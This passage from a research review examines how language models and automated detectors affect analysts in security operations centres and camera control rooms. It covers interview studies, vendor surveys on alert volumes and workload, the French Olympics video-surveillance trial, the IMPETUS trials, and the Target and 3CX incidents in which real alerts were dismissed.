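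Jonas Thurner and colleagues asked about language models, a newer kind of tool, in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Between January 2025 and April 2026, they interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. Seven were analysts and nine were security engineers. The rest were managers, chief information security officers, or red teamers, who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. Interviewees listed possible uses for a language model and placed each on a grid by impact and feasibility. They then drew an ideal workflow and argued against it.

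| Task | Would they delegate it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing incident reports | Yes | The work is tedious and the quality varies |
| Summarising news about threats | Yes | There is too much to read |
| Writing detection rules | Only with careful checking | Models confuse products and do not know the customer's systems |
| Triage | Mostly as assistance | Models do not know what is normal for the organisation |
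| Raising alerts from raw logs | Mostly no | Output varies by chance, and the logs are too large |
| Containing an attack | They disagreed | A wrong action disrupts business, but a delay helps the attacker |

One analyst considered automatic containment too risky, but another thought delay was worse because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated some responses, including the triage of "impossible travel" alerts, the type of alert Layman and Roden used in their experiment.

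The paper's title comes from the same security chief, who said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Interviewees rated over-reliance, the paper's term for automation bias, as the most serious of five risks, mainly because a model might dismiss a real attack and nobody would check. One SOC manager said that when a model works well, people skip one review and then another, until it is making decisions "and we are not even noticing it". Interviewees also attributed over-reliance to time pressure, exhaustion, lack of expertise, and explanations that sound logical even when they are wrong. A few admitted that they did not always verify a model's output.

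Most interviewees wanted models to err towards raising too many alarms. That would bring back some false alarms and leave less time for each alarm, and interviewees gave time pressure as one reason for over-reliance. Models also still raised false alarms. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft because it did not recognise them as routine.

Interviewees also disagreed about who benefits most from language models. One engineer's SOC had given junior analysts a searchable knowledge base with a language model, and they interrupted senior colleagues less often as a result. But some interviewees argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes. If so, the analysts who use the model most may be less able than their senior colleagues to check its answers.

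Practitioners described a change from one worry to the other, but Thurner and colleagues did not interview the same people before and after their SOCs adopted language models. The researchers also included over-reliance in a list of five defined risks that they presented to interviewees, which may have made it more prominent, although interviewees had already raised concerns about missed attacks without prompting.

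### Fewer cases with more to read

Raghvendra Singh, a doctoral student at the University at Buffalo who has no connection to the eSentire study, interviewed 32 professionals in finance, health care, technology and other industries. The University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* reports that AI left analysts with fewer cases to sort, but each case came with explanations, confidence scores and trails of evidence that they had to interpret. Singh calls this "explanation load".

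Analysts had to decide whether the AI was right and whether they could later defend the decision to a regulator, a lawyer or an auditor. When people and AI disagreed, organisations used second opinions, dual approvals and escalation, and asked analysts to record why they overrode a recommendation. These rules add work and may encourage analysts to accept a doubtful verdict, since agreeing requires less paperwork. Analysts' trust in the AI rose after its visible successes and fell after its errors, so the same analyst might check a recommendation more carefully one month than the next.

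The university's article, which an AI wrote and a member of staff edited, concludes that AI changes the work rather than reducing it. It gives no case counts, hours or ratings of effort to show that the work isn't reduced. Ten long cases may take more or less time and effort than 100 short ones.

### Right decisions with poor explanations

Analysts often struggle to explain their own decisions, even without AI. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, 2026) gave 12 full-time analysts six cases from their own SOC in German-speaking Europe. The analysts had 30 minutes to classify the cases and explain each decision in writing. They could use their usual tools but not AI, which was not part of that SOC's routine.

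| Case | Correct answer | Right decisions (of 12) | Valid explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Permitted traffic from developers | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Windows connectivity check | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi transmissions | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's server | Real threat | 9 | 5 |
| Malicious script | Real threat | 10 | 4 |

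Analysts made the right decision 60 times out of 72, or 83 per cent. Of the 57 explanations they gave, Moosmann and colleagues judged 22, or 39 per cent, to be valid, although their counts for each case add up to 23. Many of the others were true but uninformative. In some, the analyst repeated the name of the alert, and in one, the analyst said that the security software had recognised the file as malicious, which gives no independent reason to believe the software.

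The 83 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because an analyst who called every case a false alarm would have scored 67 per cent. The scoring also treats the connectivity check as a false alarm, although a footnote describes it as a true one because that machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, analysts made the correct decision 75 per cent of the time.

Moosmann and colleagues infer that analysts relied on intuition, but acknowledge that some may have understood the cause and explained it badly. Analysts had five minutes per case, which left little time for writing, and graders applied a high standard, judging whether an explanation showed understanding or would help another analyst.

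Neither confidence nor experience was a good guide to the quality of analysts' explanations. One analyst with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest, while another with a low opinion of their own SOC skills gave several good ones. Analysts also complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the device register. They apparently had trouble finding it in time. An AI assistant could help by gathering it, even without new data.

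These results also affect how much weight interviews deserve. An analyst who cannot explain a decision while the case is on the screen may also be unable to explain months later why an AI's advice seemed convincing.

### Three surveys from 2026

Surveys reach far more people than interviews, but most respondents are not SOC analysts. The table summarises three surveys from 2026 and abbreviates their questions.

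| | ISC2 | Ponemon Institute | SANS Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 856 cybersecurity professionals who use AI at work | 649 IT and security practitioners in North America | 536 IT and security professionals worldwide, 10% of them SOC analysts |
| Sponsor | ISC2 itself, which certifies security professionals | Crogl, which sells AI for SOCs | Backslash Security |
| Question | How has AI changed the time you spend on tasks, and your stress? | How many alerts do you receive and investigate, and how does AI help? | How often has AI guidance misled your team? |
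| Finding on workload | 63% spend more time reviewing AI output; 48% feel less stress and 32% more | 67% say AI resolves alerts faster | 65% say it misled them at least once in a year; no hours given |

ISC2's *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026) has the most detail on how work has changed. Besides the extra reviewing, 65 per cent of respondents spent more time than a year earlier deciding when to trust or act on AI recommendations. These increases are partly inevitable, because someone who has just started using AI had no AI output to review before. Tasks without AI took less time for 48 per cent, while hands-on security work took less time for 35 per cent and more for 32 per cent. Because ISC2 reports shares of people instead of hours, readers cannot calculate the net change in time.

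Among respondents who felt more stressed because of AI, 74 per cent spent more time reviewing its output, compared with 57 per cent of those who felt less stressed. The extra checking may cause stress, or people who already distrust AI may worry more and check more. Extra review does not have to make the job feel worse, since most of the less stressed group also did more of it. The more stressed group was also more likely to face frequent pressure to act on output they did not fully understand (34 per cent, compared with 23 per cent).

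Summaries of the survey sometimes make claims that its questions do not support. Sivesind (2026), in *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams*, treats the survey as evidence of a heavier mental burden, but more respondents reported a fall in stress than a rise. ISC2 (2026) states in its press release that 89 per cent of respondents have seen AI recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes. That figure comes from a question about who is held accountable for such outcomes, and includes everyone who chose any answer except that this had never happened. Some of them may only have been describing their employer's policy.

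Ponemon's respondents were more positive about speed. According to Crogl's *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026), 67 per cent said that AI helps resolve alerts faster and 57 per cent that it frees analysts for more important work. Only 62 per cent of the organisations had adopted AI, so either Ponemon asked only users or some respondents were rating a benefit they had not experienced. TechSpective adds that organisations with consistently strong security were more likely to use AI in their SOC (68 against 46 per cent). They were also more likely to run security operations in-house, so AI may not be the reason for their success.

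*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of practitioners saw significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, up from 45 per cent in 2025. The use of AI in security rose from 50 to 78 per cent over the same period, so more people had the chance to see it fail. Nine per cent said that AI had misled their team more than 20 times in the past year. That could be a very high or a very low error rate, depending on whether the team used AI 100 times or 100,000 times.

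Bromiley concludes that many teams have "picked up a new error-checking workload alongside the old one". This is a reasonable inference from the errors, but the report gives no figures for how long the checking takes. Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs, though the conclusion does not favour such products.

In a survey by Torq, a company that sells security automation, respondents spent 8.6 hours a week overseeing AI, more than a fifth of a 40-hour week, and nine in ten did not consider this a problem. In the same survey, 97 per cent were confident that AI can handle triage, but only 35 per cent used it for triage. In the SANS survey, 37 per cent were confident in AI's triage decisions without human involvement. People can believe both that AI can handle triage and that someone should check the result, so confidence figures are hard to interpret without knowing what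 the survey asked.

### How many alerts a day?

Vendors' surveys also supply most published figures for daily alerts. Vectra AI, which sells threat detection, surveyed 1,450 people, and TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026) gives the results. Kohgadai summarises Prophet Security's two published surveys in *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (2025) and *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026).

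| Survey | Respondents | Alerts a day | Not investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponemon for Crogl, 2026 | 649 | Average 4,330 | 63% |
| Vectra AI, 2026 | 1,450 | Average 2,992 | 63% |
| Prophet Security, 2025 | Nearly 300 | Average 960 | 40% |
| Prophet Security, 2026 | 250 | Average near 1,000; median about 100 | 28% |

In Prophet's 2026 survey (the last row), half of the organisations received no more than about 100 alerts a day, but a few very large ones raised the average to roughly 1,000. The other averages may be skewed in the same way, so 4,330 alerts a day may not be typical of a SOC.

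Respondents may also count alerts differently: some may include every message from every tool, and others only the grouped cases that reach an analyst. Vectra's average was 3,832 a year earlier, and the fall could reflect better filtering, different respondents or a change in counting. "Not investigated" is also vague, since an alert that software closed correctly may not have needed an investigation.

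Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026), which supplies the 28 per cent in the table, reports that an average investigation takes 75 minutes. At that rate, an organisation that investigated 72 of its 100 daily alerts would need 90 hours of work a day, or more than 11 eight-hour shifts. Respondents were probably thinking of serious investigations, not the many alerts that analysts close within minutes. Sixty per cent of respondents also said that an uninvestigated alert had later become a serious incident, which suggests that at least some of the alerts left uninvestigated are dangerous.

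Among organisations that already used AI, 72 per cent told Prophet that AI had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. This figure is based on about 100 people, since 40 per cent of the 250 respondents used AI.

### Faster cases and more mental effort

Respondents who say AI speeds up their work and those who say it makes the work more demanding could both be right. For example, an investigation might take 30 minutes, with 24 spent on lookups and 6 on judging the evidence. An AI triage agent might cut the lookups to 2 minutes but increase the judging to 10, because the analyst has to assess the agent's reasoning as well as the evidence. Each case would then take 12 minutes, 60 per cent less than before, but the analyst would spend 4 more minutes judging.

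| | Without AI | With AI, same number of cases | With AI, full shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 16 | 16 | 40 |
| Minutes on lookups | 384 | 32 | 80 |
| Minutes on judging | 96 | 160 | 400 |
| Total minutes | 480 | 192 | 480 |

If the number of cases stays the same, the analyst gains almost five hours but still spends more time judging than before. Most SOCs with a backlog would probably fill those hours with more cases. The SOC would then handle two and a half times as many cases, but judging would take up 83 per cent of the analyst's shift instead of 20 per cent, leaving the analyst more tired.

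The cases left for analysts may also be harder if AI closes the simple ones, as Bainbridge's argument about automation implies. Responsibility adds to the strain. Half of ISC2's respondents said their organisation holds the human decision-maker accountable when an AI recommendation turns out to be wrong.

None of this is inevitable. In the example, an analyst who can check the agent's work in under six minutes spends less time judging each case than before, and less time judging overall if the number of cases does not rise. Analysts may also find judging cases more satisfying than copying addresses between browser tabs, which could help explain why nearly half of ISC2's respondents felt less stressed.

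### The limits of self-reports

People are the best source on whether they feel stressed or distrust a tool, but they are less reliable about what they do. Almost everyone Thurner and colleagues interviewed mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant records and gives them to the model, as a way to reduce errors, but only one mentioned using it. Interviewees also recommended keeping models on the organisation's own servers, yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud services in their SOC. Thurner and colleagues warn that interviewees may likewise have exaggerated how carefully they check a model's output.

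Answers also depend on who takes part. ISC2 surveyed only people who use AI, and everyone in the SANS sample worked for an organisation that used AI or planned to. People who stopped using AI, or left the profession because of the workload, are likely to be missing. ISSA's *Life and Times of The Cybersecurity Professional VIII* reports that 68 per cent of 380 IT and cybersecurity professionals found their job harder than two years earlier. AI may have contributed, but so may more frequent attacks or smaller teams.

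Managers and analysts sometimes disagree about AI, though which group is more sceptical varies. Digitalisation World's *Exabeam research uncovers AI disconnect between security leaders and practitioners* describes a survey by the security company Exabeam in which executives stressed efficiency while analysts reported false positives and continued manual work. Rapid7, another security company, found frontline teams confident in AI and executives more cautious. The two findings do not conflict, because the executives in Rapid7's research were worried about how vendors handle their data, while the analysts in Exabeam's survey were talking about their workload.

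The most serious gap in the interviews and surveys is missed attacks, because analysts cannot report attacks they never noticed. In the SANS survey, 45 per cent of practitioners said their organisation tracked the time and money AI saved, but only 25 per cent said it tracked recall, the share of real attacks that the AI detects. Many respondents who call AI effective therefore know how much faster alerts are handled but not how many attacks the AI has dismissed.

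## Trials in city and video-surveillance control rooms

Operators in camera control rooms miss even more than those in cyber SOCs, because nobody looks at most of the images. SNCF, the French national railway, has about 70,000 cameras in stations and on trains but only a few dozen video operators. If 50 operators were all on duty at once, each would have 1,400 cameras to watch. The camera and staffing figures come from the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation of the French trial introduced in the first section.

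Recordings therefore serve mainly to explain events afterwards. During the 2024 Olympics, a stone marten damaged fibre-optic cables near the Château de Vincennes on three successive nights. The Paris police considered using software to detect anyone approaching the spot, but the law did not strictly allow it and the paperwork would have taken too long. People identified the animal by looking through the camera footage instead.

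### The 45 per cent claim

Companies that sell automatic detection often say that operators miss 45 per cent of screen activity after 20 minutes. ASIS International's *Human and Tech Collaboration*, an article by a co-founder of the security company HiveWatch, attributes the figure to research from the Security Industry Association, a trade body. The article gives no title, date or method for that research, so readers cannot tell what counted as "screen activity", how many screens people watched or whether they were trained operators.

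The 20-minute limit is easier to trace than the 45 per cent figure. *The Human Ceiling*, published by the vendor Ambient.ai, says detection falls below acceptable levels after about 20 minutes. It cites Mackworth's clock experiments and a guide from Sandia National Laboratories, Green's *The Appropriate and Effective Use of Security Technologies in U.S. Schools* (1999). But "acceptable" is a matter of judgement, and Mackworth's observers watched a pointer, not video. Their detection also declined far less than the 45 per cent figure implies.

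Attention declines at different rates in different people. In one test of surveillance monitoring, almost a quarter of the participants disengaged within 30 minutes, while a third showed no outward sign of disengaging. Those who disengaged detected less. A SOC has good reason to limit continuous watching, but should not use the 45 per cent figure to plan shifts or to estimate how many more incidents an AI tool would catch.

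### The IMPETUS trials in Oslo and Padua

IMPETUS designed its firearm detector, anomaly detector and social media scanner to direct operators' attention so that they would not have to watch every feed. The firearm detector alerted operators automatically, and the IMPETUS platform combined several tools in one interface.

According to Oslo kommune, the city's government, the platform went through two stages of testing there, including a live exercise with more than 200 people. Such an exercise can test whether alerts reach the right person and whether that person knows what to do, but not how often a firearm detector would raise false alarms over months on ordinary streets, where guns are extremely rare.

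IMPETUS warned that its own tools might overwhelm operators. It defines overload as extreme difficulty in picking out the few important items and combining them into a coherent assessment, so an operator may be overloaded even if every alert is accurate. IMPETUS advises SOCs to decide how many tools each person should handle and to train operators in the tools' weaknesses.

IMPETUS's *Gains and Brittleness in Joint Attention, Awareness and Sensemaking* describes a different danger, that people who monitor a process without taking part in it may become less attentive, a problem known as being "out of the loop". An operator who has been waiting for an alert instead of following the crowd on camera must wait until the alert arrives, when there is least time, to work out who arrived when and where the exits are blocked.

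The same problem can affect a whole team. Operators may interpret an event differently, and they have to talk to notice and resolve the difference. A steady supply of fresh information can make this conversation seem unnecessary, so the team may settle on a shared account that leaves out a weak but important warning. IMPETUS bases these concerns on earlier research, including studies of aviation, not on measurements from Oslo or Padua.

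### A headband that measures workload

The IMPETUS workload monitor was supposed to warn supervisors before an overloaded operator made mistakes. Its headband recorded heart rate, the variation in time between beats, and the strength of brain waves in several frequency bands. The personal model described in the first section used these signals to rate the operator's workload.

De Groot and colleagues tested the monitor on four operators in late 2021.

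| Place | Operators | What they were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo town hall | 1 | Using another IMPETUS tool during role plays outside the building |
| Padua's cyber SOC | 1 | Working on a laptop, but not assessing cyber risks, and answering questions about the monitor |
| Padua's camera SOC | 2 | Doing their normal work while viewing some IMPETUS tools remotely |

The results come from interviews, in which operators and supervisors said that the headband was comfortable, the dashboard was easy to use and the classifications made sense for the task. This is weak evidence that the readings were accurate, because people may readily agree with a reading of "high" during a simulated crisis. De Groot and colleagues report no comparison with NASA-TLX ratings, errors or response times. These tests therefore provide no measurements to support the claim on an IMPETUS page that the monitor "minimizes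 potential human error".

The monitor would also burden staff. Calibration took about four hours for the Oslo operator, and all operators would have to wear the headband on duty while a supervisor could see signs of stress on a dashboard. The team asked operators beforehand how they felt about the sensors and about providing personal psychological data, and chose the headband based on their answers. Operators might answer differently if an employer could use the readings in a performance review.

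The developers envisage a dashboard that can show readings for individuals or only for the team. Team readings would be less intrusive but would not identify the person who needs relief. De Groot and colleagues also conclude that SOCs need new procedures for helping an overloaded operator. If nobody is free to take over, the alert will tell the supervisor about an overload that he or she cannot fix.

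### France's trial around the 2024 Olympics

The French trial was much larger. By the end of 2024, it had covered about 800 cameras, 70 places and 30 events. The four participants were the Paris police, SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the town of Cannes. The first three used software from Wintics, and Cannes used software from Videtics.

SNCF and RATP routed alerts differently. At SNCF, alerts appeared in the operators' usual video system, where staff could also look at nearby cameras that had no AI. At RATP, operators in a separate room checked alerts first and passed only doubtful or confirmed cases to the security control room, which decided whether to send anyone. This kept most alerts out of the control room but added a step before help could be sent.

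The Comité d'évaluation distinguishes technical false positives, such as a shadow that the software classifies as an intruder, from operational false positives, which are benign triggers such as an authorised worker on the tracks. The table counts only technical errors as false positives.

| Event | Organisation and period | Alerts | False positives | Relevant to operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
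| Entry into a forbidden zone | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 (21%) | 11 |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 (78%) | 2 |
| Excessive crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 (12%) | 1 |
| Entry into a forbidden zone | SNCF, six events | 893 | 233 (26%) | Not given |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, Olympics | 270 | 168 (62%) | 21 |
| Excessive crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 (10%) | Not given |
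| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 | Not given |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 | Not given |
| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 | Not given |

At RATP, 75 per cent of the 2,085 alerts were technically correct, but only 14 (0.7 per cent) mattered to operators. A better detector could have removed the 516 technical errors but would still have left 1,555 alerts about real events that required no further action. RATP attributes the small number of relevant alerts partly to the many staff already in its stations, so more alerts might have mattered on an ordinary evening.

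RATP and SNCF defined relevance differently. RATP counted cases that operators passed to the control room, while SNCF counted objects that might be dangerous, such as bags whose contents could not be seen. Of SNCF's 102 correct detections of abandoned objects, 81 were cleaning equipment. Most of its false positives were station furniture, and many of the others were puddles, reflections or patches of light.

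Intrusions into forbidden zones were easier for the software to detect because the rule was simple, although perspective caused problems. In a flat image, a person standing safely on a platform can appear to have their head and shoulders over the track. Abandoned objects were harder because the software had to determine whether a bag had an owner. It sometimes failed to detect a seated owner or treated a passer-by as the owner.

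The software performed worst on fires and falls. It flagged car headlights and illuminated signs as flames and, in Cannes, a pavement as a person on the ground. The Paris police abandoned fall detection before using it in operations. Firearm detection, which only Cannes tried, initially flagged outstretched arms and missed some guns that police officers carried close to their bodies. It improved when the town used lower cameras and better settings.

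### An alert every 30 seconds

Switching on a detector before properly adjusting its settings can leave operators with too many alerts, as happened in the first test in Cannes, during the film festival in May 2024. Seventeen cameras generated 37,194 alerts in 13 days, or about one every 30 seconds. One municipal police officer was on duty at a time, around the clock. Officers handled 25,639 alerts and left 31 per cent unhandled. None of the alerts they handled required anyone to go to the scene.

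For later events, Cannes raised the alert thresholds, chose its cameras more carefully and gave officers a workstation where they could do other tasks. Officers who had been discouraged by the first test became more positive. Police went to the scene of only one alert, which was for a blunt sword someone had won at a funfair.

Raising a threshold can also suppress alerts about real events, and several organisations chose settings that produced few alerts. A density alert, for example, might require more than ten people at over five per square metre. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd-movement alerts so high that it received none during the Olympics. The low number of false positives for these events therefore does not prove that the software recognises them well.

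To count missed events, someone has to watch the same feeds as the software, or stage events and check whether it raises an alert. The Comité d'évaluation repeatedly asked for checks on a sample, but the organisations did them only occasionally. SNCF compared its incident records with the alerts and found no missed events of the targeted types on the cameras concerned. Those records may be incomplete, because operators had not watched everything. During severe crowding at the Gare de Lyon in Paris on 30 July 2024, none of the cameras set up to measure density could have captured it.

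Some kinds of event would have been simple to stage as tests. A colleague could leave a suitcase on a platform or walk into a forbidden zone, much as Rosso and colleagues inserted known attacks into network traffic. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic rowing site, the software detected two police patrols in a closed area, and a later check at the committee's request confirmed that these were the only two there that day. Two patrols are far too few to estimate recall, but the same method would work with more visits.

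### Few interventions and some extra work

By early January 2025, the state had committed about €886,000 to the trial. The Comité d'évaluation found that extremely few situations had required an intervention and would have gone unnoticed without AI. It lists one intervention by the Paris police and seven by SNCF. RATP passed 62 cases to its control room, and staff intervened in only a few of them. The Paris police also report that their command room acted on 55 of their 431 alerts during the Paralympics, but most of these actions evidently fell short of an intervention.

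Interventions are an incomplete measure of usefulness, because an operator may settle a doubt by checking a camera, without sending anyone. The Olympics were also an unfavourable test because exceptional numbers of police and staff were on the ground. The software was more useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, where it monitored a large area that had no permanent patrols. Officers on bicycles could get there fairly quickly, and drones helped them check alerts. SNCF did not use the software in stations where nobody could respond in time.

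The effect on workload depended on the number of alerts and on how well the software fit existing routines. SNCF added no operators for the trial because its early tests had produced few alerts. The Paris police had to assign someone full time to the alerts. That person had to watch the screen constantly because alerts made no sound, and record each one in a separate spreadsheet because the software could not produce the legally required log. An automatic log and an audible signal would have removed some of this work, even if the detector was no more accurate.

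Operators were mostly favourable to the trials. Five of six SNCF video operators wanted them to continue, and one did not mind the false alarms because their causes were always understandable. A Paris police operator said the technology was perhaps the future but "not the present". SNCF's operators also wanted to be able to switch off a camera that kept raising false alarms, which they could not do without a representative of the interior ministry.

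These opinions are useful evidence about how the tools fitted into the job. But the trial did not compare similar shifts with and without AI, so it cannot show whether operators noticed more incidents overall, or whether watching the alerts made them neglect other cameras.

### What France decided next

The evaluators left politicians to decide whether to end or extend the trial. In February 2025, the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, judged the results too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. It saw several reasons for a longer trial, including the support of all four organisations.

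The Constitutional Council rejected an early attempt to extend the trial because the extension had no connection with the transport security bill to which legislators had attached it, according to La Quadrature du Net (2025), a group that campaigns against surveillance. Parliament later set an end date of 31 December 2027. During debate on another security bill, known as RIPOST, the government proposed an amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, that would move the date to 31 December 2030. The opposition deputies Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues wanted to keep the 2027 date, arguing that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the technology was effective.

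The Constitutional Council upheld almost all of the RIPOST law in summer 2026, and La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) lists algorithmic video surveillance among its main measures. Political support has therefore grown faster than the evidence about missed events. A longer trial could supply that evidence, but only if it includes staged events or a review of a random sample of footage.

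### Checking a camera and checking a computer

Camera operators often have less time to check an alert than cyber analysts do. A person crossing railway tracks may be gone within a minute, and an accurate alert is of little use if the nearest guard is ten minutes away. A compromised computer usually stays where it is, and at the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, an analyst who took more than three hours to disconnect one still stopped the attack.

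Camera operators also have fewer records to search. They have the image, recent footage and perhaps a neighbouring camera, but there may be no record of who owns a bag or why someone has entered a tunnel. Existing records such as maintenance schedules could explain many alerts about people on the tracks, but suppressing those alerts automatically would be risky because an intruder could enter during planned work.

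A wrong response to an alert has immediate physical effects. SNCF sets up a security perimeter around an abandoned object about 14,000 times a year, which can disrupt travel. RATP hopes that earlier alerts will let operators find the owner on camera and avoid some of these perimeters. A mistaken weapon alert can be much more dangerous because it may bring armed police to an innocent person, as has happened at a school.

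Designers also have to decide whether the software should mark the part of the image that set off an alert. RATP would have liked this feature, which would save operators from searching a crowded scene. SNCF preferred operators to examine the whole image without being influenced. The mark might draw their attention away from something more important elsewhere in the image. A control room could test this by staging events, showing the mark to half of its operators, and comparing how long each group takes and what it misses.

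## Incidents in which an alert was raised and the response failed

Most of the evidence so far consists of counts of alerts, minutes or errors across many cases. An incident report can show who saw a particular alert, what they decided and what happened next. At the retailer Target and the software company 3CX, staff dismissed alerts about real attacks. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, reviewers correctly rejected a false alarm about a gun, but armed police still came.

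### Target, 2013

Attackers entered Target's network in November 2013 with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and put malware on the tills to copy customers' card data. Target had begun installing a $1.6 million malware detector from the security company FireEye six months earlier. According to the Bloomberg Businessweek investigation *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* (Riley, Elgin and colleagues, 2014), a team in Bangalore monitored Target's computers around the clock and reported anything suspicious to the SOC in Minneapolis.

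| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | Attackers enter the network |
| About 28 November | Symantec's antivirus software detects malicious behaviour involving a server |
| 30 November | Attackers install software to move the stolen data out; FireEye raises alerts about the same server; Bangalore notifies Minneapolis |
| 2 December | Attackers install a new version; FireEye raises more alerts; data begin to leave the network |
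| 12 December | The US Justice Department tells Target about suspicious card activity |
| 15 December | Target confirms the breach and removes the malware from nearly all its tills |

The thieves took data on about 40 million payment cards and personal details of up to 70 million people. Much of the timeline comes from the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Committee staff compiled the report from press reports and published analyses, so it does not independently confirm what Bloomberg's sources said about the alerts.

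The FireEye alerts had the highest urgency grade but only a generic name, "malware.binary", according to Bloomberg passages reproduced by ATM Marketplace. More details soon followed, including the addresses of the servers to which the attackers planned to send the data. FireEye's product could also delete malware automatically, but Target's security team had turned that function off. Another company's security chief told Bloomberg that this was not unusual, according to MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014). Automatic deletion can also remove legitimate software, so a security team may have good reason to decide for itself what to delete, but the malware then stays until somebody acts.

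Bloomberg reported that Target's security team in Minneapolis did not react to the alert. A Target spokeswoman said that staff had evaluated a small amount of the attackers' activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up" (Finkle and Heavey, *Target declined to act on early alert of cyber breach*, Reuters). The two accounts could both be true, because a decision to leave the alert would look like no reaction to an outsider. Target did not specify which alerts its staff had evaluated.

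If Target's account is right, the failure occurred during analysis, the second of the four routines. The tools had collected the information, and it had reached the people who were supposed to judge it. Two products from different companies had also flagged the same server within about two days, but there is no sign that anyone connected the warnings.

### Was alert fatigue the cause?

There is only thin evidence that alert fatigue explains the failed response at Target, although the case has become a standard example of it. The AI Incident Database's *FireEye* page lists the case under a title that begins "Excessive Automated Monitoring Alerts Ignored by Staff".

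The Senate staff wrote that Target's team might have taken the alert for a false positive "if the system was frequently alarming", but did not establish that it was. CRN's *Missed FireEye Alerts Reportedly Warned Of Security Lapse At Target* quotes companies that sell and maintain security products, which blamed a lack of resources and too many false positives at businesses in general. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) compares the case with a breach at another retailer, Neiman Marcus, where staff disregarded almost 60,000 alarms that they considered false, but this figure does not show how many alarms Target received.

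Target's chief financial officer testified in *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (Mulligan, 2014) that the company's systems logged more than a billion activities on an average day. These were routine records, such as an employee logging in to a laptop, not alerts that anyone had to read. Software reduced them to a few hundred events for the SOC, and analysts opened dozens of cases a day for further assessment.

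If "a few hundred" meant 300, and each event took the ten minutes that Kersten and colleagues estimated at another SOC, the daily work would come to 50 hours. Keeping two analysts on duty around the clock would provide 48. Target may have had fewer analysts or slower cases, but the published figures alone do not show that the workload was impossible.

Target's account is evidence that staff misjudged an alert, but it does not show why. To demonstrate alert fatigue, an investigator would need to know how staff had handled similar alerts before, how many of those had been false and how long reviewers spent on each, and none of this is public. Other explanations fit the record equally well. At the hearing, Senator Blumenthal suggested poor training or complacency, and Mulligan said that the teams working on data security reported to several different executives, according to the Senate Commerce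 Committee's *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015). The staff may also have been unsure what a generic label from a fairly new tool meant.

### 3CX, 2023

3CX makes software for phone and video calls over the internet, and had more than 600,000 customers and 12 million daily users in 2023. Attackers hid malicious code in its desktop application, so customers who installed a genuine update also installed the malware. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through a supplier they trust.

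SentinelOne, whose security software runs on customers' computers, recorded a sudden rise in detections of the 3CX application from 22 March (SentinelOne, 2023). The software detected the application by its behaviour and, by default, blocked and quarantined the installers. The same day, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether anyone else was getting such alerts. According to *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious* (Goodin, 2023), 3CX's support team knew about the alerts but took no action for a week.

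3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, disputed that the company had ignored the alerts. He said staff had checked the application on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. The scan found nothing, so they considered the SentinelOne alert a false positive, which was "not unusual for VoIP apps" (applications for internet calls). They repeated the check a few days later with the same result. They understood the extent of the breach only when another security company, CrowdStrike, gave them the details, as Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) reports.

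This reasoning is weak because a clean scan is good evidence only if the scanners would probably have recognised the malware. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 10 per cent chance that the alert was real before the check, and that the scanners clear 99 per cent of harmless files. If they recognise 95 per cent of well-known malware, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.6 per cent, by Bayes' rule. If they recognise only 10 per cent of malware that nobody has seen before, it lowers the chance only to 9 per cent. Repeating the scan adds little unless the antivirus companies have learned about the malware since.

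The attack's design may also have made the application look clean. According to SentinelOne, the application was only the first stage and fetched icon files with hidden data from GitHub, a code-sharing site. A scan of the application alone would not have examined what it downloaded later.

This failure was mainly in information collection, one of the four routines. 3CX's staff looked for more evidence but chose a source that could not settle the question. The language-model agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested made a similar mistake when they treated a search that returned no results as a sign that an alert was harmless.

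Knowledge of the product also misled 3CX's staff, who knew that calling software often sets off false alarms. In a supply-chain attack, however, attackers alter the trusted program itself. A sudden rise in detections after an update could mean that the new version behaved in an unusual but harmless way, or that someone had tampered with it. To find out which, 3CX would have had to compare the released program with the one its developers meant to release, or ask SentinelOne what behaviour had triggered the alert.

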